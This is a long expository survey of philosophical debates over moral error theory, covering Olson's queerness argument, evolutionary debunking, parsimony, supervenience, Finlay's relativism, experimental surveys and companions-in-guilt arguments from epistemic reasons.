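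Some non-naturalists admit that irreducible reasons look odd at first. David Enoch, who compares theories by awarding them "plausibility points", thinks that non-naturalism scores highest overall. Others deny that non-naturalism has this disadvantage. Parfit held that truths about reasons have no ontological implications, so accepting them doesn't commit us to the existence of anything strange. Olson finds this hard to believe. He argues that if there are reasons, then there are facts that have the property of being reasons. Parfit may have meant only that this property need not exist anywhere, in or outside space and time. But an error theorist also thinks that the property exists nowhere, and it is then unclear what makes it true that Tom's distress is a reason.

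### How Olson breaks the stalemate

Many non-naturalists find nothing queer about the favouring relation, and Olson concedes that they may be reasonable. The five steps therefore lead to a stalemate. They also don't establish the error theory, since they conclude only that moral facts are queer, not that there are none. Olson tries to solve both problems with an explanation of why people believe in moral reasons that doesn't assume there are any.

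Olson gives an evolutionary and social explanation of why people believe in irreducible reasons. Natural selection tends to favour people who keep agreements, return favours, look after close relatives and punish those who break important social rules. Moral talk helps to enforce this behaviour. If Nadia's only reason to spare Tom were that she wanted him to like her, she could escape it by ceasing to want this. If it were a rule of the office, she could ignore the rule or get her colleagues to change it. But if she believes that his distress is a reason regardless of what anyone wants or has agreed, she can't escape it in these ways. People also apply this belief to themselves when nobody is watching, and so resist temptations that would harm them later. People who believe in irreducible reasons will therefore tend to behave in ways that help them and their societies to survive, even if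 there are no such reasons.

Olson then uses Occam's razor, the principle that we should not suppose there are more kinds of thing than we need. If we can explain all our moral beliefs and practices without irreducible reasons, a theory that leaves them out is "the more ontologically parsimonious theory". Non-naturalists have to accept irreducible reasons in addition to everything in the evolutionary explanation. Olson concludes that we should do without irreducible reasons.

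Much depends on whether believing in irreducible reasons affects behaviour. People who see a child in distress usually feel bad and try to help, and emotion may influence them more than any belief about the nature of reasons. Selection could then have favoured the emotions without favouring the belief. Olson can reply that emotions are unreliable towards strangers and that an inescapable reason leaves less room for excuses. This is a plausible account of how the belief could have been useful, but it does not show that the belief spread because it was useful.

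Evers (2016), in *Jonas Olson's Evidence for Moral Error Theory*, argues that by Olson's own standards he is not justified in believing the error theory rather than non-naturalism. Olson is vulnerable to this charge. He criticised Bertrand Russell for rejecting objective goodness on grounds of economy, because a realist could reply that some moral judgments seem obviously true. He advised sceptics to find some feature of moral properties that is suspicious in itself, such as queerness. But once he allows that people can reasonably deny that the favouring relation is queer, he too relies on explanation and economy, and queerness seems to add nothing to his argument.

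*On the Defensibility and Believability of Moral Error Theory* (Olson 2016), a reply to three critics, begins by trying to clarify what it means to call moral facts queer and what this adds to the argument. It does seem to add something. A zoologist who reports a new species of beetle adds only another thing of a familiar kind to the world. Irreducible reasons would be a new kind of thing, which makes it more urgent to ask whether we need them. Their strangeness could therefore count against a theory that includes them without showing by itself that the theory is false. A non-naturalist who thinks that reasons are as familiar as beetles will still dispute how much it counts.

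### Is the simpler theory more likely to be true?

Morton and Sampson make the most detailed attempt to work out why queerness should count against the existence of anything. They ask what follows if moral facts simply strike us as queer. The reaction alone does not settle this, because it may only reflect how unlikely someone already thought moral facts were, and people can rationally start from different assessments.

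Moral facts may be fundamentally different from everything else, but such a difference cannot be enough to rule a thing out. Morton and Sampson propose a test for this kind of difference. If we add a moral fact to a world exactly like ours but without any, the new world contains a fundamental kind of thing that the old one lacked, so moral facts pass the test. But physical things pass it too, because adding a stone to a world with nothing physical in it also adds something fundamentally new, and that is no reason to conclude that there are no stones.

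An error theorist might answer that we need stones, but not moral facts, to explain our experience. Gilbert Harman argued along these lines in 1977. If Joe turns a corner and sees hoodlums setting fire to a cat, he will judge that they are doing something wrong. We can explain his judgment by what the hoodlums are doing and the moral principles Joe already accepts. Given these, the judgment is no more likely if burning cats is really wrong than if it isn't, so the wrongness seems irrelevant to the explanation.

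Morton and Sampson reject the principle behind this. If a president launches a nuclear bomb at Moscow and Russia retaliates, the launch helps explain the retaliation. Yet once we know that the bomb has hit Moscow, knowing who launched it makes the retaliation no more likely. So a fact can be part of an explanation even when it adds nothing to the probability of what it explains. They are right to reject the principle, but their example also suggests how to repair Harman's argument. The launch is relevant because it explains why the bomb hit Moscow. Wrongness would be relevant in the same way only if it explained why the hoodlums burned the cat or why Joe accepts his principles. Wrongness presumably did not cause the burning, and non-naturalists would have to show how it led Joe to accept his principles.

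Morton and Sampson conclude that the argument must depend on economy, and they ask why a simpler theory should be more likely to be true. Descartes and Leibniz thought God had made nature simple. An error theorist can't use this answer, because God is supposed to be morally perfect, and if a morally perfect being exists, so does at least one moral fact. Olson suggests that we prefer economical theories because they tend to be true. If we want true beliefs, we have a hypothetical reason to prefer such theories, so he can recommend Occam's razor without relying on the irreducible reasons he rejects.

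Morton and Sampson reply that there are two ways of being economical. Let A be everything that both sides accept, including the evolutionary history of moral belief, and let B be the claim that there are moral facts. Someone who leaves B out asserts only A, and she is at least as likely to be right as someone who asserts both, because

Pr(A) ≥ Pr(A and B).

An error theorist goes further and denies B. She therefore needs

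Pr(A and not-B) > Pr(A and B),

and no rule of probability guarantees this. It would be easy to reach the error theory if economy favoured denial as automatically as it favours silence.

She could look for evidence that is more likely if her theory is true:

Pr(E | error theory) > Pr(E | there are moral facts).

E might be the observation that people believe in irreducible reasons, or the hypothesis that evolution led them to believe in such reasons. Morton and Sampson argue that neither favours one theory over the other. On the error theorist's own account, selection favours useful beliefs whether or not there are moral facts. People would therefore come to hold these beliefs for the same reasons, and with the same probability, in a world with moral facts and in an otherwise identical world without them. The two sides of the inequality are then equal.

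This objection is powerful against anyone who treats the evolutionary explanation as direct evidence that there are no moral facts, but the explanation may still matter in another way. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two theories equally likely. She notices that people have strong moral convictions, and she thinks such convictions are ten times as likely if there are moral facts as if there are none. Her confidence in moral facts should rise from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. If Olson then persuades her that people would have the same convictions whether or not there are moral facts, the convictions no longer favour either theory, and her confidence should return to 50 per cent. That is a large drop, but Olson has given her no reason to go below 50 per cent.

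Whether someone ends up closer to the error theory therefore depends on whether she finds irreducible reasons suspicious or perfectly ordinary to begin with. Morton and Sampson doubt that there is a uniquely rational starting point. If they are right, Olson can deprive non-naturalists of a major source of support, but he cannot compel a confident non-naturalist to change her mind.

Morton and Sampson also consider a referee's objection about Sneaky Witches, who can't use their magical powers when there is any chance of leaving evidence. No observation could be more likely if these witches don't exist than if they do, so by Morton and Sampson's reasoning we seem to have no grounds for denying that they exist. Morton and Sampson reply that if our evidence really is neutral, we should suspend judgment about the witches rather than deny that they exist. They add that our evidence isn't neutral,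 because we have good evidence against magic in general. If there were magic, we would expect people to use it to get rich or cure diseases, and we don't see this happening.

The second reply explains why we can dismiss witches, but the first is awkward for non-naturalists. If we should not believe in Sneaky Witches when the evidence is neutral, then we should not believe in moral facts when the evidence about them is neutral either. Non-naturalists would need positive evidence, and Olson claims to have explained away the most obvious candidate, our moral convictions. An error theorist could also look for a counterpart to the evidence against magic. She might say that wherever we have traced a requirement to its source, we have found a person or an institution that imposed it. Non-naturalists will answer that she has left out moral requirements, which are the cases in dispute.

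### Is supervenience the better ground?

Toppinen (2016), in *Is Irreducible Normativity Impossibly Queer?*, argues that Olson has chosen the wrong argument, because irreducible normativity is not a secure basis for the error theory and the argument from supervenience is stronger against non-naturalists than Olson allows. One advantage of starting with supervenience is that the argument doesn't require anyone to find anything queer. Non-naturalists accept supervenience themselves, so they need to explain it.

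Toppinen thinks this could support expressivism, a modern form of noncognitivism, as well as the error theory. He suggests that expressivists may be able to accept irreducibly normative facts without having to explain supervenience, as non-naturalists must. James Dreier has questioned whether they can avoid this so easily. Toppinen also disputes Olson's argument that expressivism fits badly with a plausible evolutionary account of moral thought.

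In his reply, Olson says that he still finds the argument from supervenience unpromising. His case depends on whether moral principles explain the connection between moral and natural properties. If we ask why no action exactly like the hoodlums' could be innocent, the non-naturalist answers that cruelty makes actions wrong. This explains why burning this cat is wrong, but we can also ask why cruelty must make actions wrong in every possible situation, and it is much less clear that she has an answer. Toppinen seems to have the stronger argument here, at least for people who dislike unexplained necessities. Philosophers who accept such necessities elsewhere will find it less convincing.

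Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, suggests a way to avoid the problem. He assumes that the best general theories of language and of properties also apply to moral language, unless somebody shows otherwise. On the theory he prefers, properties that necessarily belong to exactly the same things are the same property. For example, being three-sided and being three-angled are one property that we pick out with two phrases. Similarly, if torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong, then torturing children for fun and wrongly torturing them for fun are one property. On this view, the difference between the normative and the non-normative lies in our words and how we think with them, and nothing has to link a moral property to a natural one because they are the same property.

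Some philosophers reject this theory. They think that being Socrates and belonging to the set whose only member is Socrates are different properties, even though they necessarily go together, because only one of them involves a set. Williamson acknowledges that such rival theories are fashionable. His own theory would make it very difficult to say what is special about an "irreducibly normative" relation, since it would treat irreducible normativity as a feature of our vocabulary. But it would not refute the error theorist, because it guarantees that "counts in favour of" picks out some relation, but not that any fact stands in that relation to any action. The example of torture begins with the supposition that torture is wrong, which an error theorist denies.

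### Moral facts without reasons

Olson gives some support for the first step of his argument, although critics have also complained that he merely asserts it. He points out that people argue about morality even with opponents who they think share none of their basic moral views, which would be odd if they took their claims to hold only relative to their own standards. He adds that moral talk regulates behaviour better if people believe in inescapable reasons. The evolutionary explanation thus has to support the first step as well as account for moral belief without moral facts, so a weakness in it would damage the argument in two places.

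A different objection is that the first step is true of only some moral facts. Townend (2020), in *Evaluative Realism and the Argument from Queerness*, argues for a realism on which moral facts are only about what is good or bad, never about reasons or obligations. Suffering could be bad without anybody having a reason to prevent it, and then there would be moral facts without the relation that Olson finds queer.

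Andric (2025), in *Values and Vampires*, defends a similar conclusion about axiology, the part of moral thought about which things are good or bad and why. He argues that many axiological judgments don't imply that there are irreducible reasons. Some judgments about moral value do imply this, but he thinks most of these don't belong to axiology, and that we can remove the few that do and keep the rest of axiology.

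Some examples support the view that something can be bad without giving anyone a reason. A dinosaur may have died slowly and in pain millions of years before anyone could have helped it. It is natural to say that its suffering was bad, even though nobody had a reason to do anything about it. An error theorist can reply that if the suffering was bad, there is at least a reason to regret it now, since facts can count in favour of regret as well as action. Townend and Andric would have to deny that badness always brings even this sort of reason, and say what is left of badness when it has no bearing on how anyone should act or feel. Mackie, who thought to-be-pursuedness would be built into any objective values, would probably have said that such a property was not what people meant by "bad".

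The proposal also has a practical drawback. Suppose it is a fact that Tom's distress would be bad, but this fact gives Nadia no reason to keep quiet. Moral realism would be true, but realists could not give her a reason not to tell the joke that applied regardless of what she wanted. Many people believe in moral facts partly because they want such reasons. Townend and Andric may be right that Olson has not refuted every form of moral realism, but the form they save is much weaker than the one he set out to attack.

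### Where Joyce and Streumer place the error

Joyce thinks the mistake is to believe in reasons that transcend every institution. He imagines Celadus, a man dragged off the street and forced to fight as a gladiator. The rules of the contest forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes, and they apply to Celadus even though he never agreed to them. But if throwing sand would save his life, the rules seem to give him no reason to hold back. Joyce denies that there are any demands that nobody could legitimately ignore in this way, but his grounds differ from Olson's. He thinks that a person's reasons depend on what she would want if she were well informed and reasoned correctly. People who begin with different desires could meet both conditions and still want different things, so nothing guarantees that any consideration is a reason for everyone. If Nadia would still want to tell the joke after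 thinking clearly about Tom's distress, the distress might give her no reason to keep quiet. Joyce therefore has an argument to offer people who find nothing strange about the favouring relation, but he has to defend a theory of reasons that non-naturalists reject.

Bart Streumer defends an error theory about all normative judgments, not only moral ones. He thinks that these judgments ascribe normative properties and that no such properties exist. Olson had written that "a plausible moral error theory must be an error theory about all irreducible normativity", and Streumer (2016), in *Why Jonas Olson Cannot Believe the Error Theory Either*, agrees. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, find it natural to ascribe to both Olson and Streumer the view that no facts are authoritatively normative, and Williams, in *Revolutionary Normative Subjectivism*,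 reports that growing numbers of moral error theorists have moved to a general error theory about normative judgments. Streumer's argument differs from Olson's, however, because it starts from supervenience, which Olson declines to rely on. Streumer argues that if two predicates necessarily apply to the same things, they ascribe the same property. Any normative property would therefore be identical to a descriptive one, and he has further arguments that this is impossible. Williamson accepts much the same criterion for when properties are identical but would resist the conclusion, since he thinks that words, not properties, are normative or descriptive. Streumer also holds that nobody can believe his theory, because it covers reasons for belief too, whereas Olson thinks that he can believe his own.

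## Whether moral judgments claim categorical authority

Many philosophers agree with Olson, Joyce and Streumer that there are no categorical reasons, yet think that plenty of actions are wrong. They reject the conceptual claim that moral judgments presuppose such reasons. Error theorists defend this claim mainly by pointing to how people treat wrongdoers who do not care.

Suppose Karl runs a care home and steals from residents who can no longer keep track of their money. Someone who tells him that the thefts are wrong will not take it back after learning that he doesn't care about the residents and isn't afraid of getting caught. Joyce makes the same point about the Nazis and the emperor Caligula. He adds that a system of values that gave no grounds for condemning such people would not be a morality at all.

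This shows that the judgment applies to Karl whatever he wants, but so do the rules of etiquette, which give nobody a categorical reason. The error theorist has to show that people who condemn Karl also think he has a reason to stop. Joyce tries to get there through blame:

1. We blame wrongdoers whatever ends they have and whatever standards they accept.
2. To blame someone is to judge that he ignored reasons that had authority for him.
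3. So we judge that moral reasons have authority for people whatever their ends and standards.

Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, disputes step 2. We do not normally blame people for neglecting their own pensions, even though the reasons they ignore have authority for them if any reasons do. Finlay suggests that we blame people when they act badly by standards that matter to us and the action comes from a bad character. This would also explain why we excuse someone who did harm in ignorance. He adds that even if blame did rest on a false belief about reasons, the action could still be wrong.

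### Moral facts that leave some people without a reason

David Brink, a naturalist realist, argued in the 1980s that moral facts are distinct from reasons to act on them. On his view, Karl's thefts are wrong because of what they do to people's welfare, but whether Karl has a reason to stop depends partly on facts about Karl.

The best argument for separating the two is that we seem to understand a man who agrees that something is wrong and asks why he should care. If the concept of wrongness guaranteed him a reason, his question would be as confused as asking whether some bachelors are married. (Brink also used this man to argue that moral judgments need not motivate, which is a different issue.)

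Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) also does not guarantee that everyone has reason to be moral. He identifies what is right, roughly, with what people would approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. Karl's thefts fail that test whatever he wants, just as asbestos damages the lungs of people who don't mind dying young. Philippa Foot had gone further in 1972 and compared the demands of morality with those of etiquette, though she later retracted the view.

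An error theorist can reply that a question may make sense even when its answer could not have been different, as when someone asks whether 7919 is prime. She can also grant that Railton's property exists and deny that it is wrongness. If Karl says "so what?" on hearing that his thefts fail an impartial test, Railton may have to admit that Karl is making no mistake. Joyce thinks that a judgment Karl can dismiss without making a mistake is not a moral judgment. The naturalist thinks it still is, so they disagree more about what "wrong" means than about whether Karl is making a mistake.

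### Wrong relative to an end

Finlay has developed the most detailed alternative. He accepts that nothing has absolute authority, and holds that calling an action wrong means saying that it frustrates certain ends or violates certain standards. Speakers rarely mention the end because their listeners share it. A rugby captain does not begin each instruction with "if you want us to score a try", and people discussing Karl need not say "relative to the protection of vulnerable people". Because the end is their own, Karl's indifference to it gives them no reason to retract the judgment. They are stricter about theft than about table manners because they care more about theft.

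The theory has more trouble with arguments between people whose ends really differ. If "wrong" is relative to one end when I use it and to another when Karl does, we may both be right when we seem to contradict each other. Finlay thinks such arguments are rarer than philosophers suppose. Opponents of abortion, for example, usually argue that a fetus is an innocent person, because they assume the other side already thinks it wrong to kill innocent people. And when someone does condemn a person with alien values, she can demand that he share her end by leaving it unstated. On this account, the judgment's apparent authority comes from how she uses the sentence, not from what it means.

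Joyce pointed out in 2006 that we are uncomfortable saying both that a murder was morally unacceptable and that the murderer did what he ought to have done, all things considered. Finlay replies that the second claim makes us uncomfortable on its own, and that Joyce, who ties a person's reasons to that person's desires, is committed to it. This is a fair objection to Joyce, but the discomfort still needs explaining. It suggests that most people assume murderers have a reason to refrain. Finlay can accept this and still deny that the assumption is part of what "wrong" means.

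In *Errors upon Errors*, Finlay (2010) describes and contests Joyce's main reply, which uses the example of a judge at Nuremberg. If the judge had begun his condemnation with "According to our standards", people would have felt that he had said too little and wanted the phrase removed. Joyce thinks relativism wrongly turns attention from what the Nazis did to how we feel about it.

Finlay agrees that the judge would have said too little, because spelling out the standard weakens the demand that everyone respect it. But he denies that his theory implies that the judge is talking about himself. If the relevant end is human wellbeing, the judge is talking about wellbeing and what the Nazis did to it, and need not mention that he cares about it. The judge can even say that the deeds were wrong whatever moral standards anyone holds, because they would have damaged human wellbeing whatever anyone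 believed.

That deals with the charge of self-absorption, but a defendant could still answer that his deeds were right relative to the end of racial purity. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Confusion of Tongues*, a review of the book in which Finlay later set out his theory, treats it as a drawback that the theory makes many shocking judgments technically true. It also notes that the theory implies most people are seriously mistaken about morality, since on reflection they take their moral claims to be true absolutely. The judge presumably wants to say that racial purity was the wrong end to pursue. Finlay can say that it was wrong relative to human wellbeing, but the defendant can reply that human wellbeing is the wrong end relative to racial purity. Beyond that, Finlay can appeal only to the demand.

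He concedes that some people may well assume that morality has more authority than it does, most likely when condemning some of the worst crimes in history to the perpetrators' faces. He has even suggested a limited error theory for some moral claims, but he maintains that ordinary moral judgments don't need this assumption.

Joyce also complained that Finlay had attacked the wrong target. Joyce said his own argument was directed at requirements that hold regardless of desires and institutions, and that it would survive if moral terms turned out to be relative. Finlay's reply seems stronger. He points out that only what someone "ought (period!)" to do, relative to nothing, could have the authority Joyce objects to. If all moral judgments are relative to some end or standard, they do not claim that authority.

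### Badness without wrongness

Townend is a realist about good and bad who holds that moral facts never involve categorical reasons. He denies the conceptual claim for only part of morality, and he accepts that nothing is strictly right or wrong in the moral sense. So he would agree with the error theorist that "Karl's thefts are wrong" is untrue, but hold that "Karl's thefts are bad" may be true.

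The main obstacle for Townend is the buck-passing account of value, popularized by T. M. Scanlon. On this account, to be good is to have other features that provide reasons. If a resort is pleasant, its pleasantness is the reason to go there, and calling the resort good only means that it has some such feature. If this account is right, nothing can be good or bad without giving anyone a reason. Townend therefore has to argue against it before he can claim that his moral facts are possible.

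Townend also has to explain how facts about good and bad could guide anyone. Scalar utilitarianism, one of the theories he considers compatible with his own, ranks actions as better or worse without making any of them obligatory. A person who cares about making things better can use that ranking. Townend thinks that facts about value, together with facts about human psychology, can support modest norms of this kind, which resemble those of ordinary practical reasoning.

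Townend claims that his view is coherent and a serious rival to others, not that it is correct. Even so, error theorists need a separate argument that badness involves categorical reasons, because evidence about "wrong" and "ought" does not automatically carry over to "bad".

### Pluralism about moral talk

The conceptual claim assumes that all moral judgments have the same commitments. Van Gorkum (2020) describes the opposing view of Michael Gill and Ragnar Francén Olinder, who think that different speakers, or the same speaker in different contexts, may use moral words with different commitments. Moberger attributes a similar view to Mackie. Suppose a hospital chaplain says that euthanasia is wrong and means that it violates a demand on everyone. A colleague says the same but means only that it violates their profession's agreed standards. The error theory might then be true of the chaplain's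 judgment and false of the colleague's.

Jens Johansson and Jonas Olson objected in 2015 that pluralism makes it hard to see how people can disagree. If the colleague changes her mind and says that euthanasia isn't wrong, she and the chaplain will think they contradict each other, but on the pluralist's account they are talking about different things. Van Gorkum notes that the objection extends to metaethics, since Olson and Finlay would also be talking past each other if each were right about a different part of moral discourse.

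A pluralist could say that the chaplain and his colleague disagree in attitude, because he wants the hospital to refuse euthanasia and she doesn't. That would explain why the argument is heated, but not why each thinks the other has a false belief, so the objection is strong here. However, it counts against pluralism only if the people in most moral arguments mean the same thing, as they seem to. Sometimes people discover after a long argument that they meant different things.

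Lillehammer, in *Projection, Indeterminacy and Moral Skepticism*, defends the more modest position that people make systematic mistakes in moral thinking, but only local ones. One is to insist that a question has a single right answer when it has several. Members of a club may argue fiercely about the correct way to elect their officers, while the club next door gets on well with a different method. People often grow out of this mistake and go on making moral judgments. They also learn that a question with several acceptable answers can still have many unacceptable ones. For example, it may not matter whether you give a patient aspirin or paracetamol, but giving her the whole bottle would be wrong.

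If people can correct a mistake and go on making moral judgments as before, the mistake was not essential to moral judgment. Lillehammer applies this argument to the belief in single right answers and to the habit of projecting our own attitudes onto other people. He does not apply it to the belief in categorical reasons, which may be harder to give up.

### Dropping the assumption and keeping the word

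One way to tell whether a false assumption is part of a word's meaning is to ask whether people who gave up the assumption would keep using the word and would still think their earlier judgments were true.

"Witch" fails this test. When people stopped believing in magical powers, they concluded that the women convicted of witchcraft had never been witches. Some people today call themselves witches, but nobody infers from this that the Salem court was right. A word can therefore survive without passing the test, because people may have given it a new meaning.

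"Simultaneous" does much better. People once assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, whoever is measuring. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, the answer depends on the observer's state of motion. If two clocks a distance *d* apart along a railway line strike noon together for someone on the platform, then for a passenger travelling along the line at speed *v* they strike about *vd*/*c*² apart, where *c* is the speed of light. For clocks a kilometre apart and a train travelling at thirty metres a second, the difference is about a third of a trillionth of a second. Physicists dropped the assumption, but nobody had to stop saying that two shops open at the same time. It also seems absurd to say that everyone who said so before 1905 was wrong.

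Finlay is more cautious about this example. He lists simultaneity, along with mass and colour, as a case where an error theory is at least a contender, and says that each case needs separate treatment. His own analogy is motion. An ancient mariner sees that one ship has stayed at anchor while another has drifted, and says so. Even if he believes that motion is absolute, what he says is true.

In 2001 Joyce distinguished these words from "witch" by the point of using them. The whole point of talking about witches was to pick out women with supernatural powers, whereas people talked about motion to describe changes of position. In 2006 he asked instead whether people could go on using a word for its usual purposes without the assumption. People can use timetables without assuming absolute simultaneity, but a witch-finder who doesn't believe in magic has no use for the word "witch."

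Joyce thinks that "wrong" is like "witch" in this respect, because people use it to make demands that others cannot escape by losing interest. Finlay answers that most moral conversation takes place between people who already share their basic values, and that it would go on much as before without assuming absolute authority. He also finds it odd that Joyce recommends keeping moral talk as a useful fiction. If moral talk would still be useful after people stopped believing in absolute authority, referring to that authority cannot have been its whole point. Joyce could reply that a word's usefulness does not settle what it refers to, since stories about witches still frighten children even though there are no witches. Finlay accepts that usefulness and reference are different, so he looks at what guides people when they apply a word.

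On his own test, people call someone a witch only if they suppose that she has supernatural powers, and they cannot make sense of a witch without any. But people call an action wrong when they think that it frustrates certain ends or violates certain standards, and they can make sense of a wrong action that the agent had no reason to avoid. Finlay thinks that we could obviously still call the murders committed by Fred West, an English serial killer, wrong even if West had no reason to refrain from them, and he regards this as decisive.

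The West example may be the best single piece of evidence against the conceptual claim. But our reaction to it is not entirely trustworthy, because people asked to suppose that West had no reason to refrain from the murders may be unable to take the supposition seriously. Someone who is still sure that he had such a reason will go on calling the murders wrong, even though the example stipulates that he had none.

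Joyce also argues that people take suffering and selfish motives as signs that an action is wrong, much as villagers took real confessions and suspicious behaviour as signs of witchcraft, even though there were no witches. Finlay replies that the signs of wrongness are too varied to make sense without a shared end. Signing an order that authorises torture looks nothing like hitting a child, and we connect them because both lead to suffering, which we want to prevent. An error theorist can agree that we notice this connection, but say that people first see that an action causes suffering and then take the further step of thinking that everyone has a reason not to do it.

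The comparison with simultaneity suggests why the verdict on "wrong" remains uncertain. Observers moving at ordinary speeds differ about which events are simultaneous, but by amounts too small to notice. People's ends are also similar enough for most purposes that neighbours can discuss a burglary without asking what "wrong" is relative to. But the ends of Karl or the defendants at Nuremberg differ enormously from ours, and these are the people for whom we most want an authority that does not depend on shared ends. David Lewis suggested in 1989 that such disputes may have no strict answer. In his view, nothing deserves the name "value" perfectly, but something may deserve it well enough, and whether to call that an error theory is largely a matter of temperament.

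In a 2013 doctoral thesis, Kalf advises error theorists to stop relying on concepts. Anything that is water is H₂O, but people used the word "water" competently for thousands of years without knowing this. Perhaps anything wrong would likewise have to involve categorical reasons, even if ordinary speakers don't have this in mind. Our ability to imagine a murderer who has no reason not to kill would then prove little, since people could once imagine water without hydrogen. But chemists discovered what water is by studying samples of it. Error theorists think there are no samples of wrongness, so they need another way to find out what it would have to be like.

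### What people say when asked

Psychologists have studied whether people without philosophical training regard morality as objective. In the best-known early study, published in 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave undergraduates statements about science, ethics, social conventions and taste, and asked whether each was true, false or an opinion. They then told each student that someone else disagreed and asked whether one of the two had to be mistaken. The students treated ethical statements as more objective than conventions or tastes, and nearly as objective as scientific facts. But their answers depended heavily on the issue. They tended to class claims about early abortion as opinion, but were much more willing to call it true that shooting into a crowded street is bad.

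In a 2011 study, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues varied who disagreed with a participant's classmate about a moral case. In one story, a man kills his child because he finds the child unattractive. When the classmate disagreed with someone from the same culture, participants tended to say that at least one of them must be wrong. They were less inclined to say so when the other party came from an isolated warrior tribe, and less again when it was an extraterrestrial whose main concern was to increase the number of pentagons in the universe. The researchers took this as evidence that many people are relativists who look like objectivists when they are thinking only about their own culture. Participants may also have doubted whether the extraterrestrial was making moral judgments at all.

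Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright (2020) thought the earlier questions had not measured beliefs about objectivity properly. Someone who says that neither side need be mistaken may mean only that the issue is difficult, or that it would be rude to insist. Pölzler and Wright designed a survey to avoid such confusions and found that most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many said that the truth of a moral claim depends both on their own beliefs and on those common in their culture.

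If Pölzler and Wright are right, it is harder to claim that objectivity is built into everyone's moral judgments. *Do ‘Objectivist’ Features Support Moral Objectivism?* lists this point among the standard replies to philosophers who infer that morality is objective from the way people talk about it. But the studies disagree, which suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Joyce says his case does not depend on what people say when asked. Finlay also gives such reports little weight, because most people would once have sworn that motion is absolute.

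In *Richard Joyce's Argument by Elimination for Moral Error Theory*, Sinclair (2025) rejects an argument from Joyce's recent book, *Morality: From Error to Fiction*. As Sinclair presents it, Joyce argues that speakers regard a moral judgment as insincere unless the person making it has the corresponding moral belief, and that this commits ordinary moral talk to robust moral facts. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not by itself support the claim that moral judgments claim categorical authority, because a robust fact need not be a categorical reason.

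The same gap limits the experiments. Arsenic is objectively poisonous, and anyone who denies this is mistaken, but the fact gives people a reason to avoid arsenic only if they want to stay alive or have some other ground for avoiding it. Brink and Railton believe in objective moral facts of this kind. A participant who says that Karl's defenders must be mistaken may agree with Brink and Railton, and may never have considered whether Karl has a reason to stop. Conversely, someone who thinks that morality varies between cultures may still believe that it binds every member of a culture, including those who do not want to follow it.

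To test the conceptual claim, a researcher would have to describe someone like Karl, make it clear that stopping would serve nothing he cares about, and ask participants whether he has any reason to stop. The researcher would then have to ask those who said no whether the thefts are still wrong. Their answers would be much more direct evidence of what "wrong" means than answers about who is mistaken, though they would not settle the question.

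Most philosophers reject the error theory. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 62 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. On a more detailed question, about 32 per cent favoured naturalist realism, 27 per cent non-naturalism, 21 per cent constructivism (roughly, the view that moral truths result from some process of reasoning or agreement), 11 per cent expressivism and 5 per cent the error theory. These figures are weak evidence of how many philosophers accept the conceptual claim. Non-naturalists usually accept it but reject the ontological claim, so most philosophers who agree with error theorists about what moral judgments mean think that those judgments are often true.

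## Whether the error extends to every kind of reason

Non-naturalists accept the conceptual claim, so they have to defend categorical reasons against the charge that they are too strange to exist. One way is to find categorical reasons that even an error theorist relies on. According to *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won't Save the Moral Error Theorist* (Murphy 2020), Mackie thought his opponents' most effective reply would be to look for "companions in guilt", other things that share the suspicious feature but that nobody wants to give up. In recent years the most popular companions have been epistemic reasons, or reasons for belief. Fossil bones seem to give everyone a reason to believe that dinosaurs once lived, including people who would rather not believe it.

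Terence Cuneo's *The Normative Web* (2007) turned this comparison into a book-length argument for moral realism. Rowland (2013), in *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons*, defends a simpler version, which goes roughly like this:

1. The error theorist says that there are no categorical reasons.
2. Reasons for belief are categorical.
3. So if the error theorist is right, nobody has a reason to believe anything, including the error theory.
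4. But people do have reasons to believe things.
5. So there are categorical reasons, and the error theorist is wrong.

Cuneo supports the parity in step 2 by examining the features that make moral facts look suspicious, from supervenience to their apparent failure to explain anything. He argues that facts about what it is reasonable to believe share these features.

Step 3 is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that the error theory contradicts itself. A claim can be true even if nobody has any reason to believe it, as it may be true that Socrates had an even number of hairs on the day he died. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) therefore prefers Cuneo's word "toothless" to "self-defeating". Cuneo thinks the consequences are worse, because without epistemic reasons no belief would be better supported than any other and there could be no arguments for anything, including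 the error theory.

Rowland defends step 4 by appealing to knowledge. If someone knows something, she is justified in believing it, and if she is justified, she has a reason to believe it. Surely somebody knows something, even if only that she doesn't know everything. An error theorist could reply that knowledge requires only a true belief acquired in a reliable way, though many philosophers would think it requires more.

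Even if all five steps are sound, they don't show that anyone has a moral reason. There could be categorical reasons to believe that dinosaurs existed and none to be kind. Cuneo reaches moral realism because he starts from the stronger premise that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either.

### Evidence without a demand to believe

Olson replies that talk of reasons for belief needn't involve anything queer. In 2014 he was willing to concede, at least for the sake of argument, that reasons for belief are categorical in one sense, but he distinguished them from evidence. Smoke is evidence of fire because it reliably indicates fire, and that is a fact about smoke and fire. An error theorist can therefore say there is evidence for her theory. People who want the truth about ethics, or whose job is to look for it, also have non-queer reasons to believe what the evidence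 supports.

Murphy reports that by 2018 Olson had gone further and rejected the parity, appealing to the function of belief. Belief, like the heart, has a function, which is to help us find our way around by carrying correct information. On this view, evidence is a reason for a belief because a belief based on it is, to that extent, working properly. This leaves open whether anyone has a reason to make sure her beliefs work properly.

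A review of *The Normative Web* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests an even simpler reading. When we call A a reason to believe B, we often mean only that A makes B more probable, given our background evidence *e*:

Pr(B | A and *e*) > Pr(B | *e*).

*Moral and epistemic open-question arguments* (2009), also a response to Cuneo, argues that epistemic facts are plausibly just descriptive facts and that moral facts are not. The title refers to a test associated with G. E. Moore. Even if we agree about everything that Karl's thefts do to the residents of his care home, we can still sensibly ask whether the thefts are wrong. But if we agree that the bones make it almost certain that there were dinosaurs, it is much harder to see what question remains about whether it is reasonable to believe in them.

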